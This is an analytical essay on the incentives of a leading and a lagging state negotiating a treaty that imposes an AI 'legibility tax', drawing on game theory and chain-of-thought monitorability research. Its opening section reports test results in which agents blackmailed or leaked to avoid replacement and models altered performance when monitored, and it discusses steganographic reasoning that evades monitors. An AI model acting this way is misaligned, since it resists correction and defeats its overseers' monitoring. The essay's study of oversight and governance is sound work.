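# Leader and laggard incentives when rival states negotiate an AI legibility tax

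## What the two states would be negotiating

Two states that compete in artificial intelligence, most obviously the United States and China, could agree to build only systems that the other side can inspect. Each would have to use a *legible design*, one that lets outsiders follow how the system reaches its decisions. A legible system may be less capable than the best system its makers could build without that restriction. This loss of capability is the *legibility tax*, and both governments would accept it in exchange for knowing more about what the other's AI is doing and why.

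### Why a state would want to look inside

States could give a lot of sensitive work to AI agents, which take instructions in ordinary language and then act on their own over many steps. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, mentions intelligence analysis, military decisions, cyberwarfare and economic planning. A rival has two reasons to worry about such agents. First, they may do things their own government never wanted. In tests, leading language-model agents have resorted to blackmail and leaks when they faced replacement, sometimes against direct orders. Second, they may be loyal to their government but break its treaties whenever that helps; the article calls these agents "henchmen". A state that suffers an intrusion by an AI agent cannot easily tell whether a minister ordered it, and will probably assume that one did. Even if the other government is acting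 in good faith, it may have no way to prove it.

Inspection would help with both worries if inspectors could read an AI system as they read a contract or a conventional computer program, but they can't. A neural network consists of billions of numerical weights, which an automatic training process adjusts until the outputs score well, and no line in it states a goal or a rule. An inspector with a complete copy could run the system and test it, but tests only cover the situations the inspector thought of. Even in those situations, the results may mislead. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that models sometimes change their performance depending on whether someone is monitoring them. Looking directly at the computation does not yet solve the problem. *A Pragmatic Way to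 Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) states that researchers cannot perfectly interpret a model's internal computation as a process of reasoning.

### Three kinds of legible design

Readable chains of thought are the most developed option. A chain of thought is the text a reasoning model writes before it answers, which a person or another AI system can read. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) explains that this text is informative because the model is trained to write whatever helps it reach a good answer and is not penalised for what it writes along the way. Across 13 evaluations in 24 test environments, OpenAI found that monitors that read the chain of thought did much better in almost every setting than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. Emmons and colleagues graded five models from 2025, and every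 model scored at least 97% on whether a human could follow the text and at least 95% on whether it contained all the steps needed. These scores measure default behaviour, though. The method does not test a model that is trying to evade its readers, and a rival state might well train one to do so.

Interpretable internals would let an inspector read a model's computation directly from its activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it works. Its appeal is that it could still work if a model stopped writing its reasoning down. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems while they run, classes the approach as "research-stage". One system it describes, LatentAudit, measures how far a model's activations lie from a reference pattern and uses that distance as a warning that an output may not be faithful. No AI company offers anything of the kind through its commercial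 interface. A treaty raises a further difficulty, because reading activations requires access to the inside of the model, which is what the owner most wants to protect.

A *modular design* consists of separate components with defined tasks and visible messages between them. An inspector can test each component alone and read the messages. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports a small experiment that suggests how this might work. Kim and Lee trained one model, the solver, only to get mathematics problems right, and a second model, the translator, to rewrite the solver's solution so that a weaker model could check it. The translator kept the solver's answer in 99.8% of test cases, with almost no loss of accuracy. But the solver stays as opaque as before, because the translated proof shows that an answer is right without showing how the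 solver found it. That is enough for arithmetic but much less useful to a state that wants to know whether an agent has hidden instructions. Kim and Lee also did not test the translations with human readers.

The option that works best today is also getting weaker. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports AISI's tests of new models before release. It finds that many of the properties behind *monitorability* (how well an observer can predict a model's relevant behaviour from its reasoning, actions and outputs) are weakening, some of them faster than AISI had expected. In one test, models had to solve mathematics problems without writing out any working. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The earlier models in the test had managed only six-minute problems. So a treaty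 that simply required a written chain of thought might reveal less each year, because models could do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

Drafters would also have to define "legible", and researchers disagree on its meaning. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) contrasts two definitions in the literature, one based on whether a weak checker can catch bad answers and the other on whether a human can read and follow the reasoning. A state that fears hidden intentions needs something closer to the second. Even under that definition, a test score alone would make a poor treaty clause. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) compares Google's Gemma, which writes its text in order, with a sibling model that refines whole blocks of text at once. The two were about equally monitorable on standard tests, but the researchers suspect that the sibling sometimes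 reasons in ways that its text does not show.

### The legibility tax

The legibility tax, written τ, is the fraction of capability that a state loses by using a legible design instead of the best unrestricted one:

τ = 1 − (capability of the legible system ÷ capability of the best unrestricted system)

If the legible system does nine-tenths as well, τ is 10%. The same loss can be expressed as a *compute multiple*, k, which is how many times as much computing the legible system needs to match the unrestricted one. Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022) recommends measuring performance losses this way because computing has a price. If a safer model has to try every task twice and keep the better attempt to match its rival, it needs 100% more computing, so k is 2. The two measures can make the same system look very different. A state with plenty of spare chips may hardly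 notice a k of 2, while a state short of chips may have to accept the lower capability.

The agreement would also bring two burdens that are easy to confuse with the tax. Inspections require staff, equipment and secure rooms, and they cause delays. They can also reveal secrets. A visit that confirms compliance may expose training methods or weaknesses, a problem that *Treaty-Following AI* calls the "security-transparency tradeoff" and that has undercut past arms control agreements. The tax lowers the capability of both sides, whereas a leaked secret helps one side and harms the other, so an agreement with a tax of zero could still fail over secrets.

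The vocabulary comes from AI safety research, where an "alignment tax" or "safety tax" is the extra burden of making an AI system aligned (so that it does what its makers intend) compared with an unaligned one. The EA Forum encyclopedia entry *alignment tax* credits the researcher Paul Christiano with separating two responses: finding ways to pay the tax, for instance by coordinating a group so that all its members pay, and finding ways to reduce it. An agreement between two states to use legible designs is a case of coordinated payment. Coordination might be necessary because, according to Leike, even a 10% performance tax could be prohibitive in a competitive market, and companies cannot bear large taxes unless somebody enforces the same standard on everyone.

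"Legibility tax" is a narrower term. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained a model at OpenAI to solve school mathematics problems in a way that a smaller model could check. Its solutions were easier for people to check but less accurate than those of a model trained only for correct answers, and the researchers called this shortfall in accuracy a legibility tax. They cite Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022) for the idea, although it never uses the phrase. In December 2025, OpenAI introduced "monitorability tax" for a related tradeoff, in which a developer replaces a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length and is easier to monitor at similar capability. OpenAI applies the term to both the extra computing and the slight loss of capability, so it covers what k and τ measure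 separately.

### Leader, laggard and a running example

The *leader* is the state with the more capable AI, and the *laggard* is its closest rival. The *lead* is the number of months by which the laggard trails. For a sense of scale, AISI compared models on cyber tasks and found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The comparison covers one skill and only published models, so it is a rough guide to the gap between the two countries.

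Suppose the leader's capability is 100, the laggard's is 80, and the legibility tax is 10% for both. If both use legible designs, their capabilities fall to 90 and 72. These numbers are hypothetical. In reality, capability may not be a single quantity, and the tax may not take the same fraction from each side.

| Situation | Leader | Laggard | Leader ÷ laggard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 100 | 80 | 1.25 |
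| Both sign and both comply | 90 | 72 | 1.25 |
| Both sign, leader secretly cheats | 100 | 72 | 1.39 |
| Both sign, laggard secretly cheats | 90 | 80 | 1.13 |

### Signing and complying

Each state must decide whether to sign and then whether to comply, and an argument about one decision often does not apply to the other. A state deciding whether to sign compares having no agreement (100 for the leader against 80 for the laggard) with having one. If it trusts its rival, it expects 90 against 72 under the agreement. If it doesn't, it must also consider the two rows in which a state cheats. When a state decides whether to comply, the treaty already exists and the rival has already given up a tenth of its capability. The leader then chooses between 90 and 100 while the laggard is at 72, and the laggard chooses between 72 and 80 while the leader is at 90.

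A leader could therefore prefer mutual compliance to no agreement, sign sincerely, and later find that it would do better by cheating. It could also refuse to sign a treaty that it would have kept, because it expects the laggard to cheat and cut the leader's advantage to 90 against 80, so a refusal doesn't prove that the tax is too high. A lower tax or a concession on another issue can make a state more willing to sign, but compliance depends mostly on whether the other side would detect cheating in time to respond.

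Legible designs do only part of that work. An inspector who reads every thought of a declared system learns nothing about an undeclared one in another building. Finding the undeclared system takes a different kind of check. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* considers monitoring the computing used for training the most straightforward, since data centres and their power supplies are large and visible.

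### What governments have asked for so far

Public accounts of the 2026 talks between the United States and China mention no proposal that either side restrict how it designs its AI. In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Washington had proposed a mechanism for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. He spoke of "moving from opaque to more transparency" between the two powers, but he was referring to incident reporting (Sedensky 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). Later that week, the two governments agreed on an incident channel and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

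The talks came closest to legibility in November, when the plan for the dialogue included sharing methods for testing advanced models, as The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But a state can describe its tests without letting anyone look at the model. When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that month, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent's account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That rule covers only who decides, so a state could follow it with a completely opaque system. Texts from the separate negotiations on autonomous weapons, and the Council of Europe's convention on AI, may contain wording closer to legibility.

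Britain has promised to work towards standards under which developers build the most capable systems with "appropriate transparency". The standards would be voluntary, because AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that the institute does not seek to impose requirements on developers.

Scholars have gone further than governments. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that states could agree to limit "uninterpretable steganographic reasoning", in which a model hides its real reasoning inside innocent-looking text. This would in effect restrict how models are designed, but the article mentions it only in passing and does not work out the terms. The draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US research group, would instead restrict the scale of AI training and dangerous research. Shih, Song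 and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, discuss how to turn the goals of AI governance into concrete claims that the other side can check. Nobody has yet done this for legibility between states. Researchers still disagree about what legibility means, so a clause on it would probably be among the harder ones to write.

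## Why a shared penalty matters less when security is relative

In 1969, soon after a hockey stick badly injured Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins in the head, Newsweek looked into why professional players skated without helmets. The economist Thomas Schelling's *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973) opens with the magazine's findings. Some players were vain or feared ridicule, and many believed that a helmet would make them play worse than their opponents. One admitted that going without was foolish but did so "because the other guys don't". He added that nobody would mind if the league forced everybody to wear a helmet.

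A column in the Taipei Times (2005) reports that players almost always favour a helmet rule when they vote in secret. Schelling's article describes no such vote, but the player's remark already contains the argument. A helmet that slows its wearer by a tenth is a handicap only against opponents without one. Suppose two equally fast players race for the puck, and each one's chance of reaching it first is proportional to speed. If only one wears a helmet, that player's chance falls from 50% to 47% (90 ÷ 190). If both do, the chance returns to 50% and both players are better protected.

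For two states, the legibility tax τ corresponds to the lost speed, and what each side learns about the other's AI corresponds to the protection. The argument needs both, because a handicap that leaves everyone's position unchanged is easy to accept but gives nobody a reason to ask for it. Hockey players had Green's injury in mind, and governments would need a comparable worry, such as mistaking a rogue agent's intrusion for a deliberate attack.

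### How two states differ from a hockey league

Schelling treats situations of this kind as versions of the prisoner's dilemma. Each party does better by making one particular choice, whatever the other does, but wants the other to make the opposite choice. Both would be better off if both gave up their preferred choice. In a large group, some members can gain from restraint even if others refuse to join, and Schelling works out how many must take part for this to happen. With only two states, both must join. A state that adopts legible designs alone loses standing and learns nothing about its rival.

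Unlike players in a league, two great powers have nobody above them who can punish a broken rule. Repeated interaction can sometimes replace that enforcement. The blog post *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), which a political science teacher wrote for students, gives an example in which each side loses 1 per round if both cooperate and 5 if both refuse. Over three rounds, each side loses 3 if both cooperate, instead of 15. But the post points out that the game changes completely if one side can eliminate the other, because then there is no next round. A government that expects advanced AI to give its owner that kind of advantage, as some people do, has less reason to rely on repetition.

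In a footnote on arms control, Schelling notes that a person might want a weapon if everyone else carries one but prefer to go unarmed if nobody does, and asks whether nations feel the same about nuclear weapons. If they do, mutual restraint can hold without punishment, as long as each side can see what the other has. Schelling thinks the temptation to arm probably remains. Even then, reliable checks could help where nobody can ban the weapons themselves.

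Schelling also assumes that all players are identical. A leader and a laggard are not, so a rule that would be neutral between equals may still favour one of them. Whether it does depends on how a government defines being ahead.

### The dispute over relative gains

Scholars of international relations debated a closely related problem in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Neoliberal institutionalists assumed that states care mainly about their own gains and were fairly optimistic about cooperation. Joseph Grieco gave the realist reply in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988). He argued that under anarchy, where no authority above states can make them keep their promises, states distrust one another and watch their relative capabilities, on which their security ultimately rests. He concluded, in a passage that Lieshout quotes in *Neo-institutional realism* (1992), that a state will turn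 down an arrangement that offers it large gains if it believes its partner will gain more.

That argument is about agreements that bring gains. A tax on both sides is a loss, and here the same attitude can make agreement easier. A government that cares more about its rank than its wealth may refuse a deal that benefits it because its rival would benefit more, and it may also accept a loss if its rival loses just as much.

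Lieshout accepts the realist premises but finds a gap in Grieco's reasoning. A state should compare an agreement with what would happen without one. It may resent an ally that gains far more from an alliance but still join if a common enemy would otherwise destroy it. A leader considering a legibility agreement should therefore compare the deal with the unrestricted race, and should not refuse just because the laggard gains more.

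Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that concern for relative gains blocks cooperation between two rivals and gives good grounds for treating their relations as a prisoner's dilemma. The obstacle is much smaller if the states' ordinary interests do not already form a prisoner's dilemma, and smaller still with more than two competitors. A bargain between the United States and China has only two parties, so this finding gives little reason for optimism about it. Snidal also allows that relative gains may shape cooperation when a few states dominate the system, as these two do in AI.

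*Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell 1991) uses a simple game to model states' apparent concern for relative gains as a result of the constraints they face, rather than as a fixed preference. The constraint that matters most here is the cost of war. According to the international relations website E-IR, cooperation has poor prospects when that cost is low and becomes feasible when it is high enough to deter fighting. If war is too costly to be a real option, a rival cannot easily turn a larger gain into a threat.

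In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco objected that Snidal had used assumptions that let him avoid the realist argument. Grieco considered Powell's model constructive but thought it left out other reasons why states are sensitive to relative gains.

Powell's approach seems the most useful for AI, because it ties concern about relative position to how damaging the use of force would be, which can differ between cases. A full-scale war between two nuclear powers would be ruinous, which should weaken the concern. Cyberattacks are much less ruinous, and a state that expects AI to make them decisive would watch its relative position closely. Relative position can also matter without any fighting. Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, models two states whose arms influence how they settle their disputes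 as well as whether they can deter or conquer each other. A government might therefore guard its lead in AI to protect its bargaining position, even if it never expects to use that lead in a war.

### Standing as a ratio

The claim that a shared penalty matters less needs a precise definition of *relative standing*, a state's capability compared with its rival's. One option is a *contest function*, a formula that turns two rivals' capabilities into each one's chance of winning. *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (Hirshleifer, 1989) compares the two main families of these formulas, which cover wars, lawsuits, elections and strikes and use the resources each side commits as inputs. The calculations below replace those resources with AI capability, which is an illustration and not a published result.

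In the older family, which the economist Gordon Tullock introduced, the odds depend on the ratio of the two sides' inputs:

leader's chance ÷ laggard's chance = (leader's capability ÷ laggard's capability)^m

The exponent m sets how strongly an advantage counts. With capabilities of 100 and 80, the leader's chance of winning is 56% if m is 1 and 66% if m is 3. As m grows without limit, the stronger side becomes certain to win, which is the assumption in Lanchester's equations of combat.

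An equal tax multiplies both capabilities by (1 − τ), which cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. Even a 50% tax, which leaves the leader with 50 and the laggard with 40, keeps the ratio at 1.25. The tax leaves the leader's chance unchanged at 56% or 66%, and would do so for any value of m and any lead. If governments see their security as relative, even a large shared tax does not change the balance between them.

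The tax also leaves each side's incentive to spend unchanged. Hirshleifer notes that the formula can include a coefficient for how effective each side's resources are. An equal tax amounts to lowering both coefficients by the same proportion, so the reductions cancel too. Hirshleifer shows that under this formula two rivals never settle on spending nothing, because if both did, either could take the whole prize with the smallest possible effort.

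### Standing as a difference

Hirshleifer thought that the ratio formula suited a fairly idealised battle, with open ground, full information and weapons that never lose effectiveness. Real conflicts have refuges, poor information and victors who get tired or distracted. In these conditions, the weaker side usually keeps something even if it doesn't resist, whereas the ratio formula leaves a side that commits nothing with nothing. Hirshleifer therefore proposed a second family, in which the odds depend on the gap between the two sides:

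leader's chance = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−a × gap))

The number a sets how much each point of the gap counts. If a = 0.1, the leader's odds of winning are exp(0.1 × gap). With capabilities of 100 and 80, the gap is 20 points and the leader's chance of winning is 0.88. A 10% tax on both sides narrows the gap to 18 and lowers that chance to 0.86. A 50% tax narrows the gap to 10 and lowers the chance to 0.73. The laggard's chance rises by the same amount in each case, and both sides' chances approach 0.5 as the tax approaches 100%.

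The value of 0.1 is arbitrary, but the size of the effect doesn't depend much on it. If a is tiny, the gap hardly matters even without the tax. If a is very large, the leader is almost certain to win with or without the tax. In between, a 10% tax lowers the leader's chance of winning by at most about 2.4 percentage points, whatever the gap. A 50% tax can lower it by up to 15 points, almost exactly the drop in the example. So a leader that thinks in differences has a real objection to a legibility agreement, but a small one unless the tax is large.

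The same formula implies that a shared tax modestly benefits both sides. An equal tax has the same effect as a smaller a, because each unit of effort moves the odds less. Hirshleifer finds that two rivals can settle on spending nothing if a is low enough for the prize at stake. In one example, a is 0.04 and the rivals can stay at peace over a prize worth 100. If a tax made everyone's effort 10% less effective, a would fall to 0.036 and the same algebra would allow peace over a prize worth 111. No AI power is close to spending nothing, so the example shows only the likely direction of the effect, which is a slightly weaker incentive to race.

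We cannot tell from theory alone which family fits AI. In *The n-player Hirshleifer contest*, Ewerhart and Sun explain that the choice depends on how luck enters the contest. The ratio formula follows if chance multiplies each side's effort, and the difference formula follows if chance adds to it. They consider the second potentially as plausible as the first, depending on the application. A rivalry between two large countries with secret programmes, dispersed data centres and nuclear weapons looks more like Hirshleifer's messy conflict than his idealised one. That favours the difference formula, though there is no record of past AI contests to test it on.

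A ratio contest becomes a difference contest when capability is measured on a logarithmic scale, on which every doubling of computing adds the same number of points. If capability works like this and legible designs have the same compute multiple, k, in both countries, each side loses the same number of points, say from 100 to 90 and from 80 to 70. The gap remains 20 and the leader's chance remains 0.88. An equal percentage tax, τ, would have left the laggard with 72 and narrowed the gap to 18. Two governments could therefore agree that the burden should be "equal" and still disagree about whether it changes the balance, because one means an equal k and the other an equal τ.

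### Weighing a rival's capability against one's own

Contest functions assume that a government cares only about prevailing. Grieco proposed a formula for a state that cares about its own payoff as well. As Lieshout restates it, the state takes its own payoff and subtracts the gap in its rival's favour, multiplied by a coefficient s for how sensitive it is to such gaps:

value = own payoff − s × (rival's payoff − own payoff)

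Lieshout noticed that the formula is milder than Grieco's verbal argument. Suppose an agreement brings a state 25 and its partner 60. According to the verbal argument, the state refuses because its partner gains 35 more. But if s is 0.7, the formula gives 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, which is positive, so the state accepts.

Collecting the terms gives a simpler version of the same preference:

value = own capability − ψ × rival's capability, where ψ = s ÷ (1 + s)

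A state with ψ = 0 ignores its rival. At ψ = 1, it cares only about the difference between them. An equal tax multiplies both capabilities by (1 − τ), so the change in each side's value is:

leader: −τ × (leader's capability − ψ × laggard's capability)

laggard: τ × (ψ × leader's capability − laggard's capability)

The leader loses at any ψ up to 1. The laggard also loses if ψ is small, but it gains once ψ exceeds the laggard's capability divided by the leader's, which is 0.8 in the running example. The tax takes 10 points from the leader and only 8 from the laggard, so a laggard that cares enough about its rival's strength is better off with the tax.

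At ψ = 0.5, the leader's value is 100 − 0.5 × 80 = 60 without an agreement and 90 − 0.5 × 72 = 54 with one. The agreement also lowers the laggard's value from 30 to 27, so both lose. At ψ = 0.9, the agreement lowers the leader's value from 28 to 25.2 but raises the laggard's from −10 to −9. At ψ = 1, the leader loses 2 points and the laggard gains 2.

| Measure of standing | Leader, before and after a 10% tax | Laggard, before and after a 10% tax |
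|---|---|---|
| Ratio contest, m = 1 | 0.56 → 0.56 | 0.44 → 0.44 |
| Difference contest, a = 0.1 | 0.88 → 0.86 | 0.12 → 0.14 |
| Own capability − 0.5 × rival's | 60 → 54 | 30 → 27 |
| Own capability − 0.9 × rival's | 28 → 25.2 | −10 → −9 |
| Own capability − 1 × rival's | 20 → 18 | −20 → −18 |

If the leader alone adopted legible designs, it would lose 10 points at any value of ψ. Under a shared tax, it loses the equivalent of 6 points at ψ = 0.5 and 2.8 at ψ = 0.9. The more the leader cares about its position relative to the laggard, the more the laggard's loss offsets its own. The offset is never complete, so the leader will sign only if inspection or some other concession is worth more to it than the remaining loss.

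The laggard gains from a shared penalty only if it cares very strongly about rank. In Grieco's terms, ψ = 0.5 means that a state gives the gap the same weight as its own payoff. At 0.8 the gap gets four times as much weight, and at 0.9 nine times. Some governments may feel this way about a dangerous rival in a crisis, but 0.9 seems too high for how a state values AI in general, given all that AI could do for its economy and its people. A laggard that is close behind needs an even higher ψ to gain, since the threshold rises towards 1 as it catches up.

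When ψ = 1, both governments care only about the difference between them, so every point that one gains is a point that the other loses, and no agreement can please both. Schelling's framework includes this zero-sum case as a limit of the prisoner's dilemma. The blog post on relative gains argues, following the political scientist R. Harrison Wagner, that any division of a disputed good is zero-sum, and that any benefit that follows from the settlement is a separate "dividend". Its example is the 1993 border agreement between China and India, which confirmed a line that favoured China, so India got less than it wanted, even though some goodwill followed. In a legibility agreement, the two sides divide standing, and the dividend would be a lower risk of accidents and false alarms. A government that does not value that dividend has nothing to gain from a tax that leaves its standing unchanged.

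### Where absolute capability matters

Governments also want AI for purposes that have nothing to do with their rivals. If a slightly less capable system fails to find a treatment for a disease, patients in both countries go without it, and preserving the capability ratio between the countries does not make up for that. The same holds for economic growth, scientific research and public services. For these purposes ψ is close to zero, and under a 10% tax the leader loses the full 10 points and the laggard the full 8.

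Few governments will care only about rivalry or only about these other goals. Suppose that three-quarters of what a leader wants from AI depends on its ratio to the laggard, and one-quarter is proportional to its absolute capability. Under a shared tax of 10%, the leader then loses 2.5% of the total. That is much less than 10%, but it may still be a significant loss for a large economy.

A legibility tax could reduce economic growth by less than its size suggests. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that intelligence will soon be abundant and that the economy will instead be limited by people's capacity to check AI's work. In their model, AI agents can produce more and more, but the value people get depends on how much of that output they can verify. If they are right, a design that is 10% less capable but much easier to check might raise output. The OpenAI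 experiment that gave the legibility tax its name produced roughly this trade-off between capability and ease of checking.

This argument is theoretical, and it supports legible designs only if they help the people who use the systems. A format that suits a foreign inspector may not save a hospital or an engineering firm any time. Catalini and colleagues also warn against relying on AI to check AI, because both may miss the same errors. And if the benefits of legible designs outweighed the penalty, companies would have good reason to adopt them without a treaty. The need for a treaty suggests that at least some of the penalty is real.

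How much the absolute losses matter depends partly on the rivalry. If Powell is right, states care less about relative gains when war is unattractive. Two governments on good terms would then care most about the tax's cost to their economies. Two governments that fear each other would mind the shared tax less, but they would also find it harder to trust each other's compliance, which would make the rest of the agreement harder to negotiate.

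Some security problems are also absolute. An equal tax keeps the balance between the two states because it weakens both, but it does not weaken a virus, an encryption scheme or a criminal group. Suppose that defending a power grid against hackers takes a capability of 75. Without an agreement, both states can do it. With a 10% tax, the leader falls to 90 and still can, but the laggard falls to 72 and cannot. At 30% neither can, although the ratio between them does not change. The hackers' systems, like those of any state that has not signed, stay at full strength. A treaty could exempt defensive systems, but each exemption would create a class of powerful AI that the other side is not allowed to inspect.

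## How large the penalty is and how many months it costs

The 10% tax in the running example is a placeholder. Researchers have measured how much extra computing it takes to make AI systems easier to follow, and their results range from almost none to more than a hundredfold increase. Most of the variation comes from the choice of design. Having a model write out its reasoning at length takes fairly little extra computing, while building a network whose internal workings people can trace takes far more. None of the experiments used a frontier system built to satisfy a foreign inspector, so they are a better guide to which designs a treaty could feasibly require than to the exact size of the penalty.

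### Smaller models that write more

For readable chains of thought, the closest thing to a measurement is the experiment behind OpenAI's term "monitorability tax". A larger network does more computing for every word it writes, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI therefore expected larger models to be harder to monitor than smaller ones of the same capability. To test this, it trained a family of models of increasing size, with a hundredfold range in the computing used for pretraining (the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text). It then trained them all on the same mathematics, science and coding problems and ran each one at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model writes before it answers.

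OpenAI compared two ways of using extra computing: letting a large model write somewhat more, or switching to a smaller model that writes much more. Switching made the system much easier to monitor but slightly less capable. OpenAI measured capability as the average pass rate on difficult science questions, competition mathematics and programming contests.

OpenAI describes the loss of capability as small. It charts the extra computing for individual cases but gives no typical multiple, so a negotiator cannot take a single k from this work. Even "small" needs some caution, because OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one was out of line with the others, possibly by chance. The test questions also came from the same subjects as the training problems, and the tradeoff may be worse in other subjects. The experiment did not account for waiting time. A model that writes many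 times as much takes longer to answer, which hardly matters in a week-long research project but could matter a great deal to a system defending a network under attack.

This penalty falls on inference, the computing that a system uses each time it runs. Smaller models need less computing to train, so savings in training would offset part of the penalty. A government that wants to run millions of agents would care mostly about the penalty, while one racing to train the next model would care more about the savings.

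### Answers that a weaker model can check

The experiments that gave the legibility tax its name produced much larger losses. In the original work at OpenAI, the model that wrote checkable solutions got about 60% of grade-school mathematics problems right, against 80% for the model trained only for correct answers, which is a τ of 25%. Kim and Lee used a similar method on a related set of problems, with a 7-billion-parameter model writing the solutions and a 1.5-billion-parameter model checking them. They then tried their own alternative, which used a separate translator.

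| System | Accuracy | τ |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, before training | 9.6% | |
| Solver trained only for correct answers | 57.0% | 0% |
| One model trained to be both correct and checkable | 22.3% | 61% |
| Solver with a separate translator | 56.9% | 0.2% |

The 61% probably overstates the penalty. Kim and Lee point out that the single model had to write its proof without reasoning first, which may have been another main cause of its poor accuracy. Both models were also small and old by current standards. Still, in both experiments, a model lost a lot of accuracy when one training process rewarded it for being both right and easy to check.

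The translator avoids this conflict because it never has to solve the problem. Kim and Lee train it in two roles. In the faithful role, it rewrites the solver's answer as a convincing proof. In the "sneaky" role, it receives the correct answer and writes a convincing proof of a wrong one. A verifier model learns to tell good proofs from bad ones, and both models improve over several rounds. Kim and Lee prove that if this process reaches equilibrium, the verifier accepts every correct proof the translator writes and rejects every proof of a wrong answer.

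The proof also guarantees that the translator is "faithful" to the solver, but only in the sense that both give the same final answer. The training doesn't compare their steps, so the solver could reach its answer by an odd shortcut and the translator could supply a clean textbook argument for it. The method also needs problems with known answers, because the verifier learns from them. Mathematics has plenty of these, but military plans and intelligence estimates don't have known answers to train on.

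Translation takes extra computing but reduces accuracy very little. The solver and the translator are the same size, so a state that ran both on every problem would use up to about twice as much computing if the two wrote equally long texts. That puts τ close to zero and k roughly between 1 and 2. The state could reduce k further by translating only the outputs that an inspector asks about, as long as it kept the originals. The choice of verifier also matters. When Kim and Lee tried one a third as large, they saw little improvement in the solutions' readability.

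### Networks that people can trace

Designs that make a model's internal workings easier to understand require far more computing. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models in which almost all the weights are zero, so each part of the network connects to only a few others. Researchers could then trace the few parts that perform a simple job, such as closing a quotation mark in computer code. These models needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of similar capability.

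This is also the best available figure for a modular design, although a sparse network separates functions inside a single model, while each component of the modular systems that a treaty might require could remain an ordinary dense network. The penalty for such a system should be much smaller than a hundredfold, but the system would also reveal much less, because the inside of each component would stay opaque. Negotiators should therefore treat the hundredfold figure as the penalty for real internal transparency with current methods, and expect it to fall if researchers find more efficient ones.

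### Readability at no cost

Some reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for correct answers, makes the model's reasoning more informative without any loss. Researchers had already noticed that reasoning text often became more revealing early in this training, although the training did not aim for this. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) tested how general the effect is by training two small open models on mathematics, code, science, instruction-following tasks and mixtures of these.

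The monitorability scores come mostly from tests that planted hints in questions and had a separate model judge from the reasoning text whether the hint had affected the answer. The score multiplies the share of affected answers that the monitor catches by the share of unaffected answers that it clears. A perfect monitor scores 1, and random 50/50 guessing scores 0.25.

In the first 300 training steps, the average score rose least for models trained only on science, by 0.06, and most for models trained only on instruction following, by 0.17. The next 500 steps added at most 0.09, and models trained only on mathematics lost 0.04. Xiong and colleagues also trained models on the other subjects and then added a stage of instruction following. With that stage, the larger model's best score was 0.64, compared with 0.54 without it, and the smaller model's was 0.57, compared with 0.42.

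Capability rose during most of these runs, so readability and capability can improve together, but the correlation between them was weak and sometimes negative. Letting models write more during training could improve their performance while reducing the gain in monitorability. A developer that cared only about performance might therefore choose different settings from one that had to pass an inspection, and the difference in performance would be a small legibility tax.

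The improvement is also less encouraging than the scores suggest, because Xiong and colleagues attribute it mainly to more uniform responses and to models paying more attention to the question. They did not find that the answers depended more heavily on the written reasoning. The text became more useful for predicting what the model would do, though it may not have included more of how the model decided.

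Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose a final training stage that rewards a model for writing reasoning that carries a lot of information about its own output. This stage doesn't use a monitor, which matters because a model trained against one may learn to fool it. The method improved monitorability in all three models they tested whose reasoning had become less revealing, one through compression of the text, one through pressure from a monitor and one through training on artificial documents. It also made unsafe responses easier to predict in models whose reasoning had not been degraded.

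If an extra stage of this kind works on frontier models, the tax on readable reasoning could stay very low. However, the tests used models with known, deliberately introduced problems, and a text can predict a model's output well without being the reasoning that produced it.

### Whether the penalty is growing

A treaty would last for years, so its drafters need to know how the tax is changing as well as how large it is now. The evidence on this is indirect, because it concerns how easily companies' released models can be monitored, and no treaty restricts those models. But if the most capable designs become harder to read each year, a fixed standard of legibility will force developers further and further from the designs they would otherwise choose.

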